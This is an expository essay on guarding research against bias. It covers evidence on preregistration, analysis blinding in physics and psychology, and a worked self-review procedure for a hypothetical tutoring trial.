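Differences in measurement probably explain part of why the benefit in the table shrinks as Registered Reports drop out. Scheel and colleagues, and Schäfer and Schwarz, counted one central result per paper, the one authors most want to come out right. van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly everything in the results section of the unregistered papers, which lowers the share of positive results, but in the registered papers they counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. Counting the two groups differently could have hidden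 a difference in how researchers treated their main predictions.

The evidence on effect sizes is also mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered publications and 0.36 in the rest. The matched comparison found means of 0.29 and 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. In Schäfer and Schwarz's sample, the 16 Registered Reports had only slightly smaller effects than the 73 ordinary preregistrations, and there were too few of them for the difference to mean much.

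The matched studies did differ in preparation. Of the preregistered studies, 55% based their sample size on a calculation of statistical power, compared with 23% of the others. They also had a median sample of 216 people, compared with 116. The larger samples are useful because a null result from a larger study is harder to dismiss. But preregistration may not have caused these differences. Conscientious researchers may both preregister and recruit more people, and researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister in any of these comparisons.

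Van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered papers spent about as long in review as other papers and were cited somewhat more often, although some psychologists had feared they would be dull and hard to publish. The preregistered papers also appeared in journals with higher impact factors, which may explain more of the difference in citations than preregistration does.

### Registration without a plan

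Economists have a registry that accepts entries with or without a detailed plan, so researchers can compare the two kinds of preregistration. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in fifteen leading economics journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, 44 with a pre-analysis plan (which sets out which hypotheses they will test and how) and 39 without one.

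One of their methods, the caliper test, compares the number of results just on the significant side of a threshold with the number just short of it. Sampling error alone would not favor either side, so an excess on the significant side suggests that researchers nudged results over the threshold or that journals preferred significant ones. Registration alone made no detectable difference to these patterns, but trials with a pre-analysis plan showed less evidence of p-hacking and publication bias, at least around the 5% threshold.

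This is what one would expect if the detail in a plan is what constrains researchers. An entry that gives a title, a start date and "reading scores" leaves the tutoring team free to use nearly every rescue on its list. But the economists with plans chose to write them, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link might not hold if journals required plans, because people who write a plan only to satisfy a rule may write a poor one. They also counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers had registered it before its end date, so some could have registered after collecting much of the data. They call their own study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted their plan before running any analysis.

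### Vague plans and silent changes

A public preregistration can still leave researchers many choices. Bakker and colleagues scored 106 psychology preregistrations on how well they ruled out 29 choices that a researcher could exploit, such as how to treat outliers or when to stop collecting data. Half came from a form with 26 detailed questions, and half from one with little guidance. Plans from the detailed form scored clearly higher. If one picks a plan of each type at random, the detailed form's plan is 49 percentage points more likely to score higher than lower. Neither form ruled out all the choices. Two trained coders who read the same plan agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time, and without knowing how many predictions a team made, readers can't tell whether one of them failed.

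Preregistration doesn't guarantee that researchers do what they planned. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first articles to carry a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that wasn't fully disclosed, and nine of these disclosed none of their changes.

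Exclusions were among the worst areas for adherence, and excluding data is the easiest way to make a failed prediction look successful. Five studies changed their exclusion rules and said so, and twelve changed them without full disclosure. Claesen and colleagues measured adherence, not whether the changes favoured the authors' hypotheses. Many changes were trivial, as when one team planned to test 80 children and recruited an extra one by mistake. But a reader who sees the preregistration badge and doesn't read the plan can't tell whether a change was trivial or helped the authors' case.

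Researchers sometimes have good reason to depart from a plan. The data may violate the assumptions of the planned analysis, reviewers may ask for a better one, or the plan may contain an error. A team that discovers it has registered the wrong formula should use the right one. The plan still matters because, although readers can judge an exclusion on its merits whenever the team made it, they first have to know that there was a twelfth school. They would also like to know whether the team chose the rule for excluding it before or after seeing the scores.

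What readers need is fairly simple:

- the original wording of the plan, next to what the team did instead
- the reason for the change
- whether anyone had seen the outcome data when the team made it
- the result both ways, where the planned analysis is still possible

The best disclosures that Claesen and colleagues found come close to this. In one study, researchers excluded eight participants under a registered rule and four more who had clearly not followed the instructions. They said which exclusions were registered and reported that putting the four back did not change the results. Van den Akker and colleagues did much the same in their own comparison. After registering, they decided it was fairer to leave out predictions of no effect, and they reported the result with and without those predictions (p = .98 and p = .96).

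The tutoring team could do this even if it had never written an eighteen-week rule. It might write: "We had no planned rule about late starts. After seeing the scores we noticed that one school began five weeks late. The gain is 0.8 points with that school and 0.9 without it." The late school makes little difference to the result, and the team would have known this if it had calculated both gains before arguing about the school.

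### The retracted paper on high replicability

A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by John Protzko and colleagues seemed to show that high replicability was possible. According to UC Santa Barbara, laboratories at four universities had used preregistration, large samples and careful replication to discover and replicate 16 new findings over six years. Even taken at face value, the paper could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because the laboratories used all these practices together.

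The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The paper had described the analyses behind the claim in its title as preregistered, but the retraction notice listed their lack of preregistration among its concerns, along with "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". One of the authors was the head of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration.

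Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, describes it in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The paper's argument held only if the rigorous practices covered the pilot studies as well as the confirmatory ones. The authors said they had preregistered the pilots, but Jessica searched the project's files and found only a handful of plans. The paper also used "original discoveries" sometimes for the pilots and sometimes for the confirmatory studies, and the estimate of how often findings replicated depended on the meaning. Two reviewers had complained before publication that details of the pilots were missing.

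One commenter on the post pointed out that many published papers have the same faults and are never retracted. The commenter also thought that preregistration can't make bad science good, but does make it harder to get apparently strong results from bad science, and so gives people less reason to run sloppy studies. Preregistration can only have this effect if somebody reads the plan. In this case the files were public, but it took two outside critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, and an investigation of more than seven months to establish that they contained no plan for the main claim.

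## Blinding: choosing the analysis and judging the method before the result is seen

A plan covers only the problems its writers foresee. The tutoring team could have written rules about attendance and missing scores and still have forgotten that a school might start late. Analysis blinding can handle problems that nobody foresaw. Someone alters the data to hide the result, the analysts develop their whole analysis on the altered data, and then they run it once on the true data. Before that final run, they can find the late school, argue about it and decide what to do without knowing which decision would make tutoring look better.

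Particle physicists adopted the method in the 1990s. In a 2015 essay in *Nature* (reported by Stanford News, 2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to do the same, and in 2017 they argued at greater length that psychology should use it. Garret Christensen, of a Berkeley group that promotes transparency in social science, quotes them as saying that the aim is to finish all the analytical decisions and debug all the programs before the experimenter sees any relevant result. The debugging matters as much as the decisions because people often start looking for bugs when they dislike an answer.

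### Feynman's story and the historical record

The usual argument for blinding begins with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops fall, and his answer was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement came out a little higher than the one before, until the values settled at the right number. He thought physicists who got a number far above Millikan's had looked for a reason it was wrong, but when their number was close to Millikan's, "they didn't look so hard".

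This is a very good description of selective scrutiny, but it doesn't fit the record well. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the published values, including these:

| Year | Physicist | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
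| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 |
| Today | | fixed by definition | 1.6022 |

The value barely changed for fifteen years and then jumped within about three, when physicists began using X-rays to measure it. Bearden published a charge that was eleven times his stated error above Millikan's. DavePhD, a user of the website Skeptics Stack Exchange, quotes a 1935 review that openly discusses two rival values more than 0.7% apart. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains that physicists traced the conflict to Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air, which rested almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle mistake. With the correct viscosity, Millikan's own data agreed with the new method.

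Wadlund's result looks most like Feynman's story. It is almost identical to Millikan's and falls below the modern value by more than four times its stated error. Wadlund may have stopped checking when he saw a familiar number, or he may have made an ordinary mistake. Bearden was willing to publish a result that disagreed with Millikan's, but we can't tell from that how much longer he spent checking it than he would have if it had agreed. Feynman described a real temptation, but this history is weak evidence that physicists gave in to it.

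### Why physicists adopted blinding anyway

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how, in 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their theory predicted 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. At around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett had obtained 2.0 and 2.3, which were roughly right. When he heard about Einstein's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

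Another case, from Oser's lecture *Blind Analyses* (2010), closely resembles the tutoring team's problem. In the 1960s, physicists reported that the A2, a short-lived particle, showed two peaks in its mass where they had expected one. They had thrown out whole runs in which the split did not appear. Their detector was so complicated that they could always find something wrong with a run, so in practice they were selecting runs by their result.

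Much smaller choices can also bias a result. Oser invents a student, Igor, who is looking for a new particle among 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules to remove uninteresting ones. Igor knows from simulations that each threshold should lie between 0.88 and 0.92, but not exactly where, so he picks whichever value makes the signal strongest. Any of those values would be defensible, yet in 1,000 simulated datasets that contained no particle, this procedure raised the chance of a three-standard-deviation "discovery" from 0.2% to 4.5%.

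How often this happens in real physics is harder to say. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, examined the measurement history of four particle properties. They compared each result with the published average at the time and with the accepted value in 2004, using the standard measure of misfit:

χ² = sum of ((measurement − reference value) ÷ stated error)²

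If the measurements differed from the reference value only by random error, χ² should be about equal to the number of measurements, roughly 80. It was 131 when they were compared with the earlier averages and 250 when they were compared with the 2004 values. So the measurements were closer to the averages physicists already believed than to the 2004 values, which turned out to be right.

Klein and Roodman admit that this does not establish bias, because physicists who share a technique also share its undiscovered faults, which would produce the same pattern. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, adds that the large shifts came with large gains in accuracy and therefore probably with new techniques. The figure of 131 also supports his argument, because it is well above 80, and physicists who were steering towards the earlier averages would have landed closer to them. Golub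 concludes that blinding has little place in physics, since it has real drawbacks and addresses a problem that may not exist.

He is right that there is little evidence of a widespread bias, but the work of a Stanford group led by William Fairbank counts against his view. The group levitated small niobium spheres to look for free quarks, which would carry a third of an electron's charge. It reported charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, almost exactly what the quark theory suggested. The physicist Luis Alvarez then proposed that the group add secret random numbers to the data and remove them only after finishing the calculations. When it did so, it got charges of +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory. Two charges are not many, but the same group did the same kind of calculation both ways and got the expected values only when it could see the results as it worked.

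An unexpected result is some evidence that the method was flawed. In the tutoring example, a null result raised the probability of a flawed trial from 10% to 14%. Supporters of blinding also sometimes overstate their case by denying this. *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) rightly warns against looking harder for software bugs when a result disagrees with expectation. But it also argues that hiding the answer loses nothing, because the value of a measurement contains no information about whether it is correct, and that can't be quite right. Blinding does withhold some information, but only until analysts have done the checks they would want for any result.

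### Four ways to hide a result

Frank Dunnington blinded himself to his result in 1932 without a computer. He was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and the formula required the angle between two parts of his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Dunnington measured the true angle only when everything else was complete, so he could not calculate his result until then.

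The modern version is a hidden offset. The KTeV experiment, which studied a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decays of particles called kaons, had its software display

displayed result = (+1 or −1) × true result + C

and kept both the sign and the constant C secret. KTeV wanted a precision of one or two parts in ten thousand, and it drew C from a bell curve about 60 parts in ten thousand wide, so the displayed number told the analysts practically nothing. The secret sign does a separate job. With an offset alone, analysts can't see the answer, but they can see whether each correction moves it up or down. That hardly matters to someone aiming for a particular number. It matters a lot to someone who just wants a bigger one, as the tutoring team does. Golub points out that KTeV had to reveal the sign early in order to assess its errors properly. It kept the offset secret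 until a week before the announcement.

Shuffling suits experiments that compare groups or look for correlations. In *Flexible Yet Fair*, Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers recommend that a data manager shuffle only the outcome column, such as pupils' maths scores, so that any link between it and the other columns is due to chance. The analysts can still see how the scores are spread and how the other variables relate to one another, so they can choose a suitable statistical model.

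Physicists looking for a rare event often mask the region of the data where it would appear. The E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for a kaon decay that the accepted theory forbade. The physicists knew which combination of mass and momentum would reveal the decay, so they hid the data in a box around those values and used the surrounding data to set their selection rules and estimate the background. By the time they opened the box, which turned out to be empty, they could no longer redraw its edges to exclude an inconvenient event or include one they wanted.

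When the result is a count, researchers can hide it by adding fake signals. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the Sun had knocked loose. Cosmic rays also knock neutrons loose, and the physicists normally discarded those. For the blinded analysis, a secret setting kept an unknown number of them in the data, so the analysts could examine each event without knowing how many were genuine. Adding events alone would still have revealed an upper limit, since the true count could not be higher than the visible one, so the observatory also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%.

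| Method | What analysts still see | What they can't see | Designs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden offset | the data, errors and quality of fit | the size of the result, and its direction if the sign is secret too | a single precise estimate |
| Shuffled outcome or labels | the spread of scores, missing data, links among other variables | any link between treatment and outcome | group comparisons, correlations |
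| Masked region | everything outside the region | events where the signal would be | searches for a rare event in a known place |
| Fake or removed events | what individual events look like | how many are real | counts and rates |

Masking carries the greatest risk of missing something. Klein and Roodman repeat a story from the physicist Burton Richter, whose team was looking for a rare decay. An earlier experiment had put its frequency below one in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing background. Then another laboratory saw the decay at about one in ten thousand. Richter's team looked again, and "the signal was right there". The team had missed it because they trusted the earlier result. Golub uses the story as an example of the harm blinding can do, although Richter doesn't mention any blinding. Golub's warning still applies to masking, because a hidden box can conceal a large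 surprise as well as a small one. A team can reduce this risk by exploring a small random part of the data openly and basing its conclusions on the rest.

### Blinding the tutoring scores

Shuffling is the natural choice for the tutoring trial. A data manager who will take no part in the analysis shuffles the final reading scores within each school. The analysts receive every column in the rows below except the true score.

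| Pupil | School | Group | Sessions attended | True score | Shuffled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on time | tutored | 57 | 63 | 66 |
| 2 | on time | tutored | 52 | 0 | 63 |
| 3 | on time | untutored | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| 4 | on time | untutored | 0 | 66 | 58 |
| 5 | late | tutored | 44 | 65 | 63 |
| 6 | late | tutored | 41 | 59 | 60 |
| 7 | late | untutored | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| 8 | late | untutored | 0 | 63 | 59 |

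The analysts notice two things. One school has far fewer sessions than the other, and somebody has a score of zero on a test where everyone else got at least 58. They ask the data manager, who confirms that whoever typed in the scores used zero for pupils who missed the test. The analysts decide to treat zeros as missing. They also decide to keep the late school, because the trial lost so little tutoring through its late start. Here is how each choice would change the gap between tutored and untutored pupils in these eight rows:

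| Analysis | Gap the analysts see | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| All eight scores | +17.5 | −15.0 |
| Zero treated as missing | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Zero treated as missing, late school left out | +6.5 | +1.0 |

An analyst hoping for a gain would see that leaving out the late school adds four points, but would know that those points are due to chance in the shuffle. The zero shows the benefit of shuffling even more clearly. It belongs to a tutored pupil, so correcting it raises the estimated effect of tutoring, but in the shuffled data it is assigned to an untutored pupil, and correcting it appears to lower the effect. The analysts have to decide what a zero means without using either number.

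The team can also use shuffled data to test the program. If the manager shuffles the scores a thousand times, the analysis should report a statistically significant effect at the 5% level in about fifty of the shuffled datasets. If it reports two hundred, something is wrong with the code or the statistical method, and the team can fix it before anyone has seen the real result and might want to defend it.

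The drawback of shuffling the scores is that it breaks the link between a pupil's final score and earlier ones, so a team that wants to adjust for earlier reading ability can't check how well the adjustment works. The manager could instead shuffle the tutored and untutored labels, which would keep each pupil's scores together. But then the manager would have to remove the attendance column, since a pupil who went to 57 sessions was obviously tutored.

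Blinding also doesn't make anyone look for mistakes. Most applicants in Ferman and Finamor's job test missed the 99s even when their answer looked wrong, and an analyst with shuffled data wouldn't even have a strange result to warn them. Oser's remedy is to list every check you would do after an absurd answer and do them all before you know the answer.

When the analysts have finished, they write down their decisions, save a copy of the program and ask the manager to run it on the true scores. Suppose the gain for all twelve schools is 0.8 points. They have agreed beforehand to report this blind result.

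Suppose a week later someone discovers that one school had swapped its tutored and untutored labels. Shuffled scores could not have revealed the swap. In that school the tutored pupils seemed to do two points worse, when they had done two points better. With twelve schools of equal size, the correction adds 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.3 points, and the gain becomes 1.1. Klein and Roodman say blinding doesn't oblige anyone to publish an answer they know is mistaken. Oser's rule is to report the blind answer, explain the mistake, give the corrected answer and say that the correction came after unblinding. He also advises writing down in advance which checks will follow unblinding and what the team will do if one fails. The tutoring team would report both 0.8 and 1.1 and explain the swapped labels, so that readers could judge the correction for themselves.

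### The muon's magnetism

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab is a well-known recent example of blinding. It measures the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and the measurement depends on a very accurate clock. Two physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock to run at a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret. After years of analysis, the collaboration's members voted in February 2021 to learn the rate. The muon was more magnetic than the consensus prediction. Combined with an earlier result from Brookhaven, the measurement differed from the prediction by 4.2 standard deviations.

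Agreement with theory would have been the safe result, but many physicists hoped for a discrepancy, which might have pointed to unknown particles. Blinding protected the measurement from both preferences. In 2025 theorists replaced the 2020 prediction with one that used a different method of calculation and agreed with the experiment. Without blinding, the collaboration could have kept correcting its result until it matched the prediction that theorists later abandoned.

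### A hundred and twenty teams

These examples show that blinding can work in large physics collaborations. The best test of whether it is practical elsewhere comes from psychology, where Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers compared it with preregistration in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023). In that project, 120 teams used the same data to answer the same questions about religion and well-being. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analyses, and 59 developed theirs on blinded data.

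The teams with blinded data departed from their plans less often, and when they did, they changed fewer aspects. The evidence for this was strong, with a Bayes factor of 71, meaning the data were 71 times as probable if blinding reduces deviations as under the alternative. The researchers also found strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of 13, that the two methods took about equally long, although they had expected blinding to save time. They found no evidence on whether blinding felt like less effort, and moderate evidence on whether it was less frustrating.

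The difference in deviations is useful but not very surprising. A blinded team has already seen the missing values and odd distributions and can plan for them, whereas a team that preregisters has to guess. Fewer deviations therefore mean that the plans were better informed, not necessarily that they were less biased. The experiment didn't measure whether blinding made the conclusions more accurate, which would have been hard with real survey data because nobody knows the true answer. It also had no group that used neither method, so it can't show how much bias either method removed.

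Dutilh and colleagues recommend combining preregistration with blinding. Preregistration would commit the tutoring team to its prediction and main outcome, and blinding would let the team decide how to handle the late school without making the whole analysis exploratory.

### Rating a study before knowing what it found

Blinding can also help people judge an experiment they didn't analyse. In the 1979 death-penalty study, every student knew the results, so there was no way to tell which ratings of the methods were fair. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, added a blinded comparison in four experiments with 4,010 people. Participants read how researchers had carried out a study. A randomly chosen half rated the method before learning the result, and the others rated it afterwards.

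The 2022 dissertation *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, by Jared Celniker, gives the details. In the third experiment, 912 people read about a comparison of murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, which concluded that the death penalty deters violent crime. Their average ratings of the method, on a scale from 1 to 7, depended on how effective they had already thought the death penalty was:

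| Prior belief that the death penalty deters | Rated before the result | Rated after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than average | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Stronger than average | 5.19 | 5.32 |

Before seeing the result, everyone gave the method about the same rating. Afterwards, the doubters lowered their ratings by more than a point, while the believers raised theirs by about a tenth of a point, a change that could easily be chance. The other experiments tended in the same direction. The bias came mostly from people marking down unwelcome studies, much as disconfirmation bias would predict, and there was little sign that they rated welcome ones more highly.

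Celniker and Ditto tried to separate wanting from expecting by first asking people how strongly they supported the death penalty, as a measure of what they wanted, and how well they thought it worked, as a measure of what they expected. In the third experiment, each answer influenced ratings made after the result even when the analysis controlled for the other, and Celniker and Ditto conclude that preferences and prior beliefs bias people independently. That seems right but limited, since the two answers were closely correlated (0.76) and most of their influence was shared. The smaller experiments were less consistent. In one on the death penalty, only expectation had a clear separate effect, and in one on trigger warnings, only support did. Support is also a rough measure of wanting a particular result, since someone can favour the death penalty as just punishment without caring whether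 it deters anyone.

As with Koehler's scientists, a Bayesian could defend part of the drop in the doubters' ratings, because Celniker's scale included broad questions, such as how valid the results were. But it also included a question about whether ten pairs of states were an appropriate sample, and it is hard to see why an unwelcome result should make ten pairs too few.

The blind ratings were not a perfect standard either. In the last experiment, on a study of whether liberals or conservatives are more biased, liberals rated the method higher than conservatives did even before seeing the result, and Celniker could not explain why. People who rated an unwelcome study's method blind thought better of it and generally found the study somewhat more credible, but in most of the experiments, rating it blind made no significant overall difference to how far they changed their minds.

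These participants were members of the public with political opinions. They were not researchers, and they were reading about strangers' work, so a team may well treat its own trial differently. Even so, the tutoring team could easily borrow the procedure. It could describe the trial to a colleague, including the late school, and ask whether the trial was a fair test before telling the colleague the scores. (Some journals review whole papers this way.)

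### Blinding the people who measure

Analysis blinding is easy to confuse with the older practice of keeping the people who measure an outcome from knowing who received the treatment. In the tutoring trial, whoever marks the reading tests wouldn't know which pupils had tutors. An unblinded marker can bias the scores themselves, and shuffling them later won't remove that bias. But an analyst could still drop the late school even if the tests were marked perfectly.

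Blinding has a famous origin in Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when nobody in the room knew the answer. The horse had been reacting to small movements that people didn't know they were making. Observers can also mislead themselves when they record data. Jeng cites a 1978 review in which Robert Rosenthal compared what people wrote down with what machines recorded, across about 140,000 observations in 21 psychology studies. About two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half or so expected without bias.

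Medical evidence conflicts on how much it matters to blind the people who assess outcomes. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured by the odds ratio, by about 36%. Helene Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2020) used 142 meta-analyses to study the blinding of patients, the people treating them and assessors. In the subset of meta-analyses that allowed a comparison, they found no average difference in estimated treatment effect between trials with blinded assessors and trials without.

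The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain some of the conflict. The earlier study isolates the effect of blinding better, because when two assessors judge the same patients, little else separates them. But researchers may use two sets of assessors mainly when they already suspect that the outcome is easy to misjudge. The larger study covers more typical trials, but trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in many ways that could hide an effect. Even without blinding, there is little room for bias in marking a reading test with fixed answers. There is much more in grading an essay, and a team can usually cover up the group labels with almost no effort.

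### How blinding fails

Analysts can sometimes work out the hidden result from the data they can still see. If the manager in the tutoring trial had shuffled only the labels, the attendance column would reveal the real ones. The BABAR experiment in California, which studied differences between matter and antimatter, hid its main number with an offset. An ordinary graph of when particles decayed would still have shown the answer to anyone who knew how to read it, so BABAR had to disguise the graph as well. An offset is also useless if it is small compared with the effect, since adding a secret number between −1 and 1 would not conceal a six-point gain.

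Some work is very hard to blind. Klein and Roodman doubt that any method can help when a person has to inspect events one at a time and decide which to keep. The tutoring team would have the same trouble if it measured its outcome through interviews in which pupils talked about their tutors.

Blinding also does not protect against a fault that affects the data regardless of the analysis. The OPERA physicists blinded their neutrino measurement by using outdated timing and distance values until the analysis was complete, but a loose optical fibre still distorted the result.

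Another risk is that after three months of work, someone may peek at the true data to make sure that everything is all right. Large collaborations make this harder by requiring a wider group to approve the unblinding. They can also give separate teams different secret offsets, so that the teams can't compare answers too early. Without such precautions, a second analysis is a poor substitute for blinding because, as Oser points out, the second team may stop when it gets the same answer as the first.

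Blinding is hardest for small teams because the person who collected the scores often analyses them too. Dutilh and colleagues say that it requires at least two people, one to manage the data and one to analyse them. A researcher working alone can have a program shuffle the data and hide the key, but the original file is still on the same computer. Giving the file to a colleague before looking at it solves that problem. In a trial with a few dozen pupils, though, a researcher who has marked the tests may remember who did well, and there is no good solution to that.

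## When the result arrives: symmetric checks and self-review

Blinding ends when the team runs its analysis on the true scores. Everyone then knows that the tutored pupils gained only 0.8 points, which brings back the risk of selective scrutiny. Self-review, a fixed procedure by which the team tests its own reasons for doubt, lets it look for faults without letting the result decide how hard it looks:

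1. Record the result before investigating it.
2. Run a fixed list of checks, the same for any result.
3. For each further suspicion, write down which way the fault would have moved the result and how far, then test it.
4. Ask whether the same fault would have been grounds for rejecting a welcome result.
5. If doubt remains, repeat the experiment.
6. Stop looking for faults at a point chosen beforehand.

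Psychologists have tested versions of the fourth step, with mixed results. Most of the rest is advice that nobody has tested as a procedure for researchers.

### Recording the result and running the fixed checks

The record needs only a few lines giving the prediction, the planned analysis, the estimate with its confidence interval, the date, and who has seen it. The team should also save the data and the program as they were when the result arrived. After a week of corrections, people forget which number came first, and a decision someone made on Thursday because of Monday's result starts to look like part of the original plan.

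The fixed checks for the tutoring trial might be these:

- Compare the pupils in each group with the randomisation list.
- Read the file that describes the data, and look for codes that stand for missing scores.
- Compare the average and spread of scores across schools.
- Recalculate the main difference from the raw scores in a separate program.

Reading the description would have caught the 99s that most applicants missed in Ferman and Finamor's job test. These checks are hardest to do after a good result, when nobody feels the need for them. The team could agree that no estimate goes into a slide or an email until someone has signed off on every check. People are more likely to follow this rule if the checks take an hour rather than a week.

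### Testing a suspected fault

People will suspect faults that the list doesn't cover. For each one, the team should write down how the fault would work, which way it would push the result and the most it could have pushed it. This is often enough to tell whether the fault could explain the result. The team predicted 4 points and got 0.8, so it is looking for something that could have removed 3.2 points. A hot classroom on the day of the test would have lowered everyone's scores and left the gap between the groups about the same.

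If a fault could be big enough, the team needs a test that doesn't depend on whether the gain goes up. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a test tube. Nautilus' *The Trouble With Scientists* reports that when critics pointed out that a spike in their gamma-ray measurements was at the wrong energy, Fleischmann and Pons moved it, with only a vague remark about calibration. They could have tested that explanation by measuring a source of known gamma-ray energy, because a badly calibrated detector would have misplaced those gamma rays by a matching amount.

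The team should then ask whether it would have rejected a six-point gain because of the same fault. It is easy to say yes, but old records can test that answer. If an earlier, successful trial also had a school that started late and nobody proposed dropping that school, the answer is no.

### A log for the tutoring trial

Suppose the team predicted a gain of four points but wrote no rule about late starts. Its log might look like this:

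| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Monday, result | Planned analysis, run once. Gain 0.8 points, 95% interval −1.9 to 3.5. We predicted 4. Data and program saved. |
| Monday, fixed checks | Groups match the randomisation list. No missing-score codes left in. Separate program gives 0.8. Both groups at School 7 average 30 points below the other schools. |
| Suspicion A | School 7's papers went through the scanner with the wrong answer key. This would hide any gap there, so the gain is too low. At most it hid 4 points in one school of twelve, or 0.3 overall. |
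| Test of A | A colleague who doesn't know the groups marks 20 papers by hand against both keys. If the scanner's scores match the wrong key, we re-mark the school. |
| Outcome of A | All 20 match the wrong key. School 7's gap goes from 0 to 2.4 after re-marking. Gain now 1.0, interval −1.7 to 3.7. **Fault confirmed and corrected.** |
| Suspicion B | School 3 began five weeks late (noticed after we saw the result). If gains build up evenly, it lost a quarter of its 4 points, or 0.08 overall. |
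| Outcome of B | Far too small to explain the shortfall. Gain without School 3 would be 1.1. **Rejected as an explanation; School 3 stays in.** |
| Would we reject a six-point gain for this? | A: we would have corrected the key whatever the result. B: no. We would have put it in a footnote. |
| Friday, end of search | Report 1.0, and also 0.8 with the reason for the change. Mention School 3. |

The team found the error in the answer key with a check it would have run whatever the result. Even with the key corrected, the result doesn't support the prediction, because the interval still ends below four points. The team should not treat the whole trial as void just because it found an error.

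### Repeating the trial and ending the search

The log can't rule out bad luck or a fault that nobody thought of. The earlier calculation showed that bad luck is the more likely explanation if tutoring works. Repeating the trial helps check for both. In the laboratories Dunbar studied, more than half of the unexpected results that scientists followed up occurred again.

The team should decide before the repeat how it will combine the two trials. Suppose a second trial of the same size finds a gain of 3.0 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.7. On its own, this looks like a success, but the average of the two trials is 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.9, which suggests that any benefit is smaller than the team predicted.

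Even this average overstates the evidence for tutoring. If a team repeats a trial only after a null result and then tests the combined data at the usual 5% level, its overall chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. Using a threshold of 2.9% for both tests brings that chance back to 5%, but the combined result here (p = 0.04) would not meet it.

The search for faults needs an end because a determined team can find something wrong with any school. With 20 tutored and 20 untutored pupils in each school, and a standard deviation of 15 points in their scores, chance alone makes the gap vary between schools with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Suppose the team starts from the corrected gain of 1.0 and finds a reason to drop whichever schools did worst:

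| Worst schools dropped | Typical gain in the remaining schools |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 |

Five excuses are enough to produce the predicted result, and every one of them could be true. The team might therefore agree to stop looking for mistakes on Friday, or once it has tested every suspicion that could account for at least one point. After that, the team still has to correct any serious mistake that someone happens to find.

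### Tests of considering the opposite

The best support for the fourth step comes from two of the psychologists behind the death-penalty study. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 people. In the one on social issues, the researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The tutoring team has to ask almost exactly the same question about its late school.

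Asking people to consider the opposite corrected their bias more than asking them to be fair. The same was true in the second experiment, where people tested their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also worked, so the team may do better to write out an imaginary six-point result than to remind itself to be objective.

A later test was much less encouraging. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), a Registered Report, compared considering the opposite with two other techniques, teaching people about bias and telling them about social norms. Untreated participants preferred reading their own side and were biased in judging evidence. None of the three techniques significantly reduced the bias in judging evidence, and only the social-norms message reduced one-sided reading. Considering the opposite may still have a small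 benefit that the test didn't detect, but a team shouldn't rely much on that instruction alone.

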